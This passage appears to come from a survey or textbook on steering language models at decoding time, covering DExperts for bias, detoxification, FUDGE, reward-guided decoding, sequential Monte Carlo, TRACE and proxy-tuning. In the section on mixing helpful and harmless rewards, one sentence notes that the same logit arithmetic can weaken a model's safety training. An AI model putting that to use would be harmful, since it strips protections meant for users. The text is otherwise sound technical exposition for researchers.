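The DExperts formula can also be used to reduce social bias directly. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) trained an anti-expert on Reddit sentences that express stereotypes and an expert on sentences that reverse them. They trained each model on about 500 sentences for gender, about 500 for race and about 950 for religion. After the prompt "The woman worked as a", this pair should make "doctor" more likely and "nurse" less likely.

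Guides with 1.2 billion parameters steered Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-2 Small guides steered GPT-2 Medium, with α = 1 in both cases. Training the guides took about five minutes. The table shows the results for Llama before and after steering.

| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score (50 is best) | 67.3 → 62.4 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 62.8 → 56.1 |
| Gap in regard (lower is better) | 1.56 → 1.07 | 1.57 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 3.15 |
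| Gap in toxicity (lower is better) | 0.15 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 4.81 → 6.49 |
| Hellinger distance (lower is better) | 19.4 → 25.8 | 10.0 → 28.3 | 10.1 → 23.6 |
| Sensible choices, percent (higher is better) | 94.9 → 92.8 | 92.2 → 88.3 | 92.2 → 84.9 |

The stereotype score is the percentage of test sentences in which the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical word than to its opposite. Regard measures how favorably a text portrays a group. The Hellinger distance measures how much the model's next-word predictions differ between groups. The last row shows how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical word or its opposite than to an unrelated word.

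For all three kinds of bias, the first two measures improved and the next two got worse. Tong and colleagues think the stereotype score is better suited to measuring bias in word choice, and suggest that the Hellinger distance reflects the average case and the stereotype score the worst case. Another possible explanation is that an expert trained on reversed stereotypes still learns to treat the groups differently. The results come from single runs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

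The stereotype score also depends on the guides' training data. With GPT-2 Small as the base model, guides trained on the Reddit sentences reduced the gender score from 62.7 to 58.1. Guides trained on sentences from StereoSet, the dataset used to calculate the score, reduced it to 46.6. Some of that extra improvement is probably because the training sentences resemble the test.

Tong and colleagues noticed another problem when they examined the probabilities of individual words. If the anti-expert learns "The woman works as a nurse" and the expert learns "The woman works as a doctor", the ratio can penalize the word "nurse" itself instead of its association with women. They suggest adding sentences such as "The man works as a nurse" to the expert's training data. Toxicity guides that penalize "gay" have a similar problem, and training on more harmless sentences containing that word might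 help.

### Detoxification tests in 2026

Researchers still use many of the measurements from 2020, but on newer base models. Saglam and Kalogerias tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B alongside GPT-2 Large. They chose models without safety training because these are more likely to produce toxic text. They measured each model's perplexity with a larger model from the same family. The other families' perplexities were 23 to 58 percent higher when measured with a Qwen model instead.

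The comparison included DExperts and GeDi only on GPT-2, because the available versions depend on components built for that model. On the newer models, the baselines were RAD and SASA, another method that adjusts the output.

TIDE slightly changes the numerical representation of the prompt, checks the continuation's toxicity score with Perspective, and repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. On GPT-2 Large and difficult prompts, its toxic rate was 0.003, far below those of GeDi and DExperts. But the evaluation uses the same score and threshold to define toxic text, so a rate near zero is almost guaranteed.

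Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the outputs with a different classifier, Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, the average maximum toxicity under Perspective was 0.156 for TIDE and 0.209 for RAD. Under Detoxify, the figures were 0.114 and 0.121, so most of TIDE's lead disappeared. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large lead under Detoxify, with 0.091 against 0.237. Detoxify is not fully independent either, because it was trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions.

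DExperts remains a common baseline, but newer methods usually do better. *UniDetox* (2025) trains the base model on specially generated text, and its results varied less than those of DExperts across GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four models on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes indirect hate speech, and scored the output with Detoxify. Its method reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18, a larger reduction than any baseline achieved, including DExperts.

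Shao and colleagues still used a small toxic model, but they used it to clean training data. A larger model rewrites hateful texts while the program lowers the scores of words that the toxic model favors, and the base model is then trained on the rewritten texts. They evaluated the kinds of hate covered in training, such as racism and sexism, separately from hatred of disabled people, which the training data left out. This tests whether a method also works on a kind of hate it wasn't trained on.

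Work on social bias has moved toward scoring candidates as well. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini and three small open models on 200 prompts in English and Urdu, covering eight kinds of bias. In the most effective version, the model critiqued and revised its candidates one after another. Another version uses less computation because it intervenes only at words that might be biased. For models that judge such words well, it needs about twice the computation of ordinary generation.

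## Does steering word by word give the whole text the attribute?

GeDi and DExperts adjust the probabilities for one token at a time and rescale them to sum to one before moving to the next. But a harmless word can lead to a bad sentence, and by the time bad words become candidates, the text may have few good ways to continue.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), a model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Before each step, the program removes every token that would break the rule. The model still writes "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then can't complete "mortgage", because "mortg" already has five letters.

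### A two-step example

Suppose a text has two steps. The base model picks A or B with equal probability, then writes a good or a bad ending. The ending is good 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. The expert and the anti-expert also pick A or B with equal probability. After either choice, the expert writes a good ending 90 percent of the time and the anti-expert does so 10 percent of the time.

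There are two ways to apply the guide. *Whole-text reweighting* multiplies the base model's probability for each complete text by the text's likelihood ratio and rescales once at the end. *Token-level* steering, as in DExperts, rescales after every step. With α = 1, they give these results:

| Text | Base model | Likelihood ratio | Whole-text reweighting | Token-level steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
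| A, good ending | 5% | 9 | 9.9% | 45.0% |
| A, bad ending | 45% | 1/9 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| B, good ending | 45% | 9 | 88.9% | 49.9% |
| B, bad ending | 5% | 1/9 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Whole-text reweighting picks A about 11 percent of the time and produces a good ending 98.8 percent of the time. Token-level steering still picks A half the time, because both small models give A and B equal probability, so the ratio at the first step is 1. It produces a good ending about 95 percent of the time, because the guide can still raise the chance of a good ending after A from 10 to 90 percent.

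This late correction works less well as good endings after A become rarer. If good endings follow A only 1 percent of the time and B 99 percent, token-level steering produces a good ending 72 percent of the time, while whole-text reweighting still does so 98.8 percent of the time. Truncation makes the problem worse. With *p* set to 0.9, as in DExperts, the program would discard the good ending after A before applying the guide, so half of all texts would end badly.

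The difference comes from the rescaling. Let $r_t$ be the likelihood ratio of the token at step $t$. Token-level steering gives a text the probability

$$\prod_{t} \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; r_t^{\alpha}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<t})\; r_t(v)^{\alpha}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Whole-text reweighting has the same numerators but divides by a single constant, so it favors texts for which the product of the $Z_t$ is large. Each $Z_t$ is the average of the ratios (raised to the power α) over the tokens the base model might write next. It is large when the base model already tends to continue in ways the guide favors. In the first version of the example, it is 1 after A and 8.1 after B, and token-level steering divides this information away. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses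 the same product to measure how much a hard constraint, such as a rule of grammar, has distorted a given sample.

The same thing happens without a guide when a user lowers the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares every token's probability and rescales at each step, which is different from squaring the probability of the whole text. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 and a single possible ending, and another has 0.6 and ten equally likely endings. Sampling at the lower temperature picks the first word 31 percent of the time, but squaring the probabilities of whole texts and then rescaling picks it 82 percent of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where a word with a few very likely continuations may be a better choice than one with many unlikely ones.

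The two-step example assumes that the small models learned nothing about how texts that begin with A tend to end. Real guides learn from complete texts, so they can pick up some of this. If researchers trained the pair on the base model's own texts, sorted by their endings, 10 percent of the good texts and 90 percent of the bad ones would begin with A. Bayes' rule would then give the correct chances of a good ending, 10 percent after A and 90 percent after B. (DExperts, which multiplies by the odds instead of the probability, would overshoot and pick A only about 1 percent of the time.) But the guides for GeDi and DExperts learned from comments and reviews that people wrote, and text that follows a given word in those may tend to end differently than it does in the base model's text.

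### FUDGE predicts how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein's FUDGE uses a classifier that reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. The classifier trains on every *prefix*, or opening stretch, of each labeled text, and each prefix carries the label of the complete text. The first three words of a formal letter are therefore labeled formal, even if they could begin any letter.

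In the two-step example, a perfect classifier would predict a good ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. FUDGE would pick A 10 percent of the time and then rule out the bad endings, exactly as conditioning on a good ending requires.

This holds for texts of any length, provided that the predictions are right for the base model's own continuations. The correct prediction is an average over all the ways the base model might finish the text:

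$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} P(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\; P(a \mid x)$$

The prediction before a token is then the average of the predictions after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities. That average is also the number by which the program divides when it rescales. So each step divides by the prediction that the previous step multiplied by, and everything cancels except the two ends:

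$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, \frac{P(a \mid x_{\le t})}{P(a \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{P(x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = P(x \mid a)$$

In their test on Shakespeare's couplets, Yang and Klein came fairly close to meeting the condition about continuations. They trained the classifiers for meter, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million texts generated by the base model, GPT-2 Medium. Hardly any of these texts contained a correct couplet. The program then had to complete the closing couplet of each of the 154 sonnets with a line that met the requirements for meter, rhyme and sentence ending.

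| | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning, though its lines had a higher perplexity. Shakespeare's own lines fail the automatic check more than half the time because it does not accept his older pronunciations and looser rhymes. One of FUDGE's lines had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. It could have used "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

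FUDGE also kept to a topic better than weighted decoding with a list of topic words. Human judges found 75 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 49 percent for weighted decoding. On a five-point scale for fluency, FUDGE scored 4.2 and weighted decoding 2.5, because weighted decoding often made the model repeat the listed words. For the topic of space, FUDGE wrote about a "mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list, but it led naturally to the listed word "Earth".

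The gains were smaller when Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make translations from Spanish more formal. The average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the BLEU score for accuracy stayed at about 22. The classifier learned from formal and informal sentences written by people, not from the translation system's own output, so the proof above does not apply. This mismatch may explain part of the weaker result, but translation also leaves much less freedom than open-ended writing.

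At every step, FUDGE needs a classifier score for each of the 200 most likely tokens, while GeDi's guide covers the whole vocabulary in two passes. The classifiers in these tests were small recurrent networks, and each test took at most 15 minutes on one graphics processor. With a larger classifier, computing the 200 scores would take a lot of computation. FUDGE also cannot choose a token outside the top 200, even if that token is the only one that leads to a good ending.

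### Reward models for unfinished texts

Later methods replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a *reward*, a number that rates how good a text is. In Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding (RAD), the scorer learns to predict the finished text's rating from every prefix, as FUDGE's classifier does. Unlike FUDGE, RAD gives later prefixes more weight in training. The scorer saves its computations for the earlier text, so it processes only one more token for each extra candidate. RAD reduced toxicity more than GeDi and DExperts did, even though its scorer learned from comments written by people, which do not show how the base model would continue a text.

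Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put such scorers on a firmer footing. Their scorer estimates the *value* $V$ of a prefix, which is the average reward of the finished texts when the base model completes it. The program then samples from

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x_{\le t})}$$

where λ sets the strength. They compared two ways to train the scorer. The first is FUDGE's, in which every prefix has the finished text's reward as its target. They prove that under certain conditions this leads to the same solution as training on the true values, provided that the base model wrote the training texts. The second, CD-Q, borrows from reinforcement learning. Its target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so it can learn from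 texts that the base model did not write.

Even a perfect value estimate would not reproduce whole-text reweighting, which multiplies each finished text's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the text's reward. Suppose one word always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both have a value of 1, so controlled decoding treats them alike. At λ = 1, whole-text reweighting would favor the second word by a factor of about 5. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than one for whole texts.

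In their experiments, steering worked better with units longer than a token. In *blockwise* decoding, the base model writes several drafts of the next stretch of text. The program keeps the draft with the highest value and continues from there. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 drafts per block worked about as well as writing 50 complete responses and keeping the best. When the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise decoding improved substantially on the other methods, while token-level steering improved on them only a little, but choosing among complete responses still worked best. Longer blocks generally did better than shorter ones.

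One reason may be that unfinished texts are hard to score. On pairs of complete responses, the two value scorers agreed with human preferences about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The scorers started from the same model as the base, so they were not small guides, but in a further test they also worked on larger base models without retraining.

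Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found a similar ranking with Llama and Qwen models of 3 billion parameters. Choosing the best of several complete responses balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any token-level method. On Llama, an automatic reward model rated the responses from every token-level method as less helpful than the unsteered model's, although they were also less harmful. CD-Q was the strongest token-level method. The other two scored prefixes poorly, either because their reward model was trained only on complete responses or because it treated every prefix of a preferred response as preferable.

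*GenARM* goes back to a guide in the form of a language model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) write the reward of a response as a sum of log-probabilities:

$$r(x) = \sum_t \log P_r(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

They train the guide $P_r$ on pairs of responses so that the total is higher for the response people preferred. At each token, the program multiplies the base model's prediction by $P_r(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/\beta}$, where a smaller β means stronger steering. Like any language model, the guide scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. With a base model and a guide that each have 7 billion parameters, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds. A competing method, Transfer-Q, took 131 seconds because it drafts a short continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing one.

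In a comparison on 300 prompts judged by GPT-4, GenARM won 66 percent of pairs against Transfer-Q and lost 28 percent. Against DPO, which fine-tunes the base model itself on the same preferences, GenARM won 48 percent and lost 45 percent. A 7-billion-parameter guide steering a 70-billion-parameter base model closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the untuned model and a version tuned with DPO. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend GenARM's design to several preferences at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

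GenARM still has the problem shown in the two-step example. The paper proves that a sum of token log-probabilities can express any reward for a complete response, up to a constant for each prompt. But GenARM rescales the probabilities after every token, so in general it does not sample from the whole-text distribution that this reward defines. The guide can compensate only if it has learned to give low scores to words that the base model is likely to continue badly, and the preference pairs may or may not teach it that.

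### Correcting the course with several drafts

*Sequential Monte Carlo* steering recovers the whole-text distribution by writing several drafts side by side. In the version that builds on token-level steering, it works as follows:

1. The program extends every draft by one token, using the steered probabilities.
2. It gives each draft a weight equal to $Z_t$, the number that token-level steering divided by.
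3. It draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts are copied and poor ones disappear.
4. It repeats these steps until all the drafts are finished.

In the two-step example, about half of 100 drafts begin with A and half with B. At the second step, each draft with A gets a weight of 1 and each draft with B a weight of 8.1, so the new set has about 11 drafts with A and 89 with B. Token-level steering then finishes 98.8 percent of them well, the same as whole-text reweighting. On the prompt about the Fed, Lew and colleagues show that this kind of steering avoids the dead end and produces fluent sentences about the Fed buying debt. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses similar weights to correct the difference between lowering the temperature and sharpening whole texts.

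The correction is only approximate with a limited number of drafts. With four drafts, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all begin with A, and copying them cannot bring B back. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which combines several language models in this way, notes that the estimated distribution is biased for any finite number of drafts but approaches the right one as the number grows. Each draft also needs its own predictions from the large model. Lew and colleagues reduce this work by storing the computations shared by drafts with the same opening, and they put the total computation close to that of beam search, an older method that also keeps several drafts.

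The weights in step 2 show a problem only when the next token is due, which can be too late if the trouble lies many words ahead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore train a network to estimate how each draft will turn out. They prove that the ideal weight for a prefix is the average score of the finished texts the base model would produce from it. For a yes-or-no attribute, FUDGE's classifier predicts this same quantity.

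If FUDGE's classifier overrates a word, FUDGE becomes too likely to choose it, and no later step corrects the error. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the final weights depend on each finished text's actual score, so a poor prediction wastes drafts but doesn't change the distribution the method approaches as the number of drafts grows.

Getting closer to the whole-text distribution helps only if the guide's scores are reliable enough. GeDi averages its evidence because slight preferences multiply over a long text, but whole-text reweighting has no such safeguard. At α = 2, it turns odds of 9,000 to 1 into more than 80 million to 1, even if the preferences are unrelated to the attribute. Token-level steering limits this effect because it compares only the candidates for one position at a time.

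### TRACE looks ahead with a simpler model

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calculates the average over all possible endings instead of training a network to estimate it. This calculation is infeasible with a transformer, because the number of endings grows exponentially with their length. The paper's method, TRACE, therefore replaces the base model in the calculation with a *hidden Markov model*, an older and much simpler kind of language model. At each step, the model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states (4,096 here), and the state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. All endings that start from the same state can therefore share one calculation.

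1. Once for each base model, the program samples 10 million texts from it and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them.
2. Once for each attribute, it fits a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a text's weights is its estimated probability of having the attribute.
3. Before writing, it works backward from the end of the text and calculates, for every state and position, the average product of the weights still to come.
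4. At each step, it estimates which state the text is in, uses the stored averages to find the probability of the attribute after each candidate, and multiplies the base model's predictions by the results.

For GPT-2 Large, the first step took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, but adding an attribute takes about ten seconds. Generation takes 1.1 times as long as without steering, compared with 2 to 3 times for GeDi and DExperts.

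Weng and colleagues report much lower toxicity for their method than for earlier ones, but they took the figures for GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE from older papers. The table adds the unsteered result from Liu and colleagues' test, the source of the GeDi and DExperts figures.

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, in the DExperts test | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
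| GeDi, same test | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, same test | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| FUDGE, from a separate test | 0.302 | 0.371 | 13.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, in the TRACE test | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.5 |

Unsteered GPT-2 Large was only half as likely to produce toxic text in the TRACE test as in the DExperts test, probably because Perspective API had changed in the meantime. Comparing each method with the unsteered model in the same test is therefore fairer. By that measure, TRACE lowered toxicity probability by 90 percent, DExperts by 75 percent and GeDi by 58 percent. TRACE still leads, with little loss of fluency, but its lead is smaller than in the raw figures. The FUDGE result is hard to interpret because its average maximum toxicity is below that of DExperts, but its toxicity probability is nearly three times as high. Its perplexity of 13 also suggests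 repetitive text.

TRACE also had an advantage in training. Its token weights were fitted to Perspective's scores for GPT-2 Large's own continuations, and Perspective then scored the results, whereas the guides for DExperts learned from human labels. A separate test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gives some independent support: TRACE raised Gemma 2B's rating from 4.39 to 4.69 on a scale where 5 is least toxic, about as much as fine-tuning with DPO did.

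The token weights ignore context, so "her" gets the same weight in "grabbed her" and "thanked her". They also reproduced Perspective's scores far less accurately than a neural classifier did. Weng and colleagues conclude that looking ahead precisely with a crude classifier can work better than looking ahead roughly with a good one. The advantage in training could also explain part of the result. A run with the same token weights but no hidden Markov model would show how much looking ahead contributes.

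## Can a small model's fine-tuning be carried over to a large model?

The guides in DExperts learned one attribute from text that researchers had selected for it. The same formula works with other pairs of small models, and developers have already published many suitable ones. For example, Meta released its Llama 2 models in an untuned version, which only continues text, and a chat version fine-tuned to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. The difference between a small model's two versions reflects everything the fine-tuning changed, so adding it to a large untuned model might make the large model behave as if it had been fine-tuned the same way.

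Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, called this *proxy-tuning*. Their lead author had also led the work on DExperts. The expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and α is 1:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z + z^{\text{tuned}} - z^{\text{untuned}}\right)$$

Unlike the DExperts guides, this pair needs no matched training data, because one model is a further-trained copy of the other.

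The sum can also be grouped as $z^{\text{tuned}} + (z - z^{\text{untuned}})$. The term in brackets contrasts a large untuned model with a small one, as in contrastive decoding, so proxy-tuning can also be seen as adding to a small chat model what the large model has learned beyond the small untuned one.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the same method separately. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which one. The large untuned model knows the facts but might give his year of birth instead. With invented probabilities for three possible answers, the arithmetic looks like this:

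| Answer | Small untuned | Small tuned | Ratio | Large untuned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| New York | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The ratio is the same for both cities, so the large model's probabilities determine which of the two is more likely. None of the three models would have given Paris a probability above one half on its own.

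### Fine-tuning as an implicit reward

Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula with a result from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty for its distance from the untuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

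$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is the untuned model with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One can also go in the other direction, from a tuned model to a reward. Take any tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and define

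$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the solution gives back $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ exactly, with $Z(x) = 1$. Every tuned model is therefore the best possible model for some *implicit reward*, even if its training involved no rewards. Vicuna, for example, was trained to imitate conversations that people had shared online.

So far this is only a rewriting, and it would hold just as well for a model that fine-tuning had ruined. The substantive step is to take the reward from a pair of models of size $M$ and apply it to an untuned model of a different size $N$:

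$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{N}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}^{M}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{M}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty β has canceled, which explains why proxy-tuning can work without a control strength. But the derivation does not show that a large model would have learned the same reward as a small one. For example, if fine-tuning trains a small model to decline questions it cannot answer, the reward it learns may be higher for declining even on questions the large model could answer.

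Rescaling the formula over whole responses would require a sum over every response the model could write. Mitchell and colleagues instead rescale after each token, as DExperts does. This would cause no error if all three models were the same size, because the two untuned models would cancel and leave the tuned one. With different sizes, it only approximates reweighting whole responses, as token-level steering generally does. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative called weak-to-strong search, which uses the small pair's log-ratio to re-rank candidates. The paper itself transfers implicit rewards to larger flow models, which are used to generate images. For these models, the reweighting has a closed formula and needs no search.

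Rewards can be added together, so a user can also mix several kinds of fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless. The two goals conflict on a question such as how to steal a neighbor's guitars. They combined the implicit rewards as

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{help}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{safe}}$$

and found that changing λ moved the responses smoothly from one goal to the other. Applying the mixture to the 70-billion-parameter model gave better combinations of the two than the small model could reach, again without further training. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training, a use that Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, list among its earlier applications.

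### What a small pair did for Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, then compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. These models are several generations old, but few later tests include such a direct comparison. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
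|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade-school math (percent correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Continuing hateful statements (percent toxic) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (percent correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers (percent true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

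On average, proxy-tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned model and the chat model, but results varied widely by task. It closed only about half of the gap in math. On open-ended answers to misleading questions, it scored higher than the chat model, which counts as closing more than 100 percent of the gap.

The figure also overstates the method's benefit because it is measured from an untuned model. That model mostly fails these tests because it does not respond to the request, so any chat model closes much of the gap. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76 percent. A fairer measure is the method's gain over that small model, which was 9 points in math and 3 to 6 points on the other tests, except toxicity, where there was no room to improve.

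The gain in truthfulness is the most surprising result. When answering misleading questions in its own words, the proxy-tuned model gave true responses 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for the 70B chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it knows, and that steering avoids this. The proxy-tuned model may also have avoided false answers by declining to answer more often, but this can explain only a small part of the difference, because the share of informative answers fell by just one point. However, the chat model did much better on the multiple-choice version, so the evidence that steering preserves knowledge is mixed.

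Liu and colleagues also varied α from 0.2 to 2. The share of true answers rose with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

Other tests used experts trained for one purpose. For programming, the expert was a 7B version of Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on general code and then on Python. Liu and colleagues trained the trivia and math experts themselves. The programming scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

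| | 7B expert alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Python questions from Stack Overflow | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Grade-school math | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

The trivia result is close to that of direct tuning, as one would expect if the small expert supplies the answer format and the large model supplies the facts. In programming, the steered model barely beat the small expert on one test and did worse on the other. With a 13B base model, it did worse than the expert on both tests. The expert alone therefore did better in three of the four programming comparisons.

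In the regrouped formula, proxy-tuning adds to the code expert the contrast between a large and a small general-purpose model. Liu and colleagues suppose that a model already specialized in code gains little from more general training, which may explain the result. The size of the change may also matter. Code Llama had extensive additional training, so its difference from plain Llama 2 probably includes much that a 70B model had already learned or would have learned differently.

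Proxy-tuning can also transfer patterns that the large model would almost never produce by itself. The solutions used to train the math experts end with four hash symbols followed by the final answer, and more than 99.7 percent of the proxy-tuned models' solutions did the same. DExperts might have prevented this, because it discards unlikely tokens before applying the guide.

Leaving out truncation seems to do little harm here. Mitchell and colleagues tested a mild form of truncation that ignores the contrast between the large and small untuned models for tokens the small chat model finds improbable. Responses averaged 0.30 factual errors without this filter and between 0.29 and 0.35 with it, depending on the cut-off. This is probably because the tuned and untuned small models share most of what they learned, including their misjudgments of rare tokens, so these misjudgments mostly cancel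 in the ratio.

### Style, reasoning and facts

Liu and colleagues measured how much proxy-tuning raised the probability of each token the steered 13B model chose. In solutions to math problems, the average increase was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 for tokens to the right. Writing the left side, such as "16 − 3", requires deciding what to calculate, and that choice determines the "13" on the right.

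In answers to the misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most were in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat mainly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge. The phrases are better evidence for this than the equations, because a model that has written "16 − 3 =" is probably already confident of the next number. That number's probability therefore has little room to rise, whatever fine-tuning teaches.

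Mitchell and colleagues approached the same question by varying the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately. *Up-scaling* combines a large untuned model with the fine-tuning of a small one, as in proxy-tuning. *Down-scaling* combines a small untuned model with the fine-tuning of a large one. It shows what fine-tuning contributes when only that stage is large, but it has no practical use because it requires a large chat model that one could run instead.

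The tests covered three families of models, with up to 180 billion parameters, and used 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. Up-scaling mostly improved factual accuracy, closing nearly 70 percent of the gap between a small chat model and a large one. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness.

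This fits the view that models acquire their knowledge before fine-tuning, but the factual accuracy scores are uncertain. Crowdworkers checked 100 responses, about half of which contained an error according to GPT-4, and agreed with GPT-4 on only 61 percent. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them. GPT-4's checks may well be more reliable than a hurried crowdworker's, but Mitchell and colleagues were judging disagreements about a method they had designed.

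In one example, the up-scaled model was asked how many calories are in a cup of cauliflower, and it wrote almost what the small chat model would have written. The large model mainly affected a few parts of the response, including the number of calories.

### Transferring long reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of steps before answering, and often checks its work or tries another approach along the way. Developers train this behavior with reinforcement learning or with examples from a stronger reasoning model, and both are expensive for large models. Reasoning is also harder to produce by steering than tone or politeness, because the guide has to sustain a line of reasoning over thousands of tokens.

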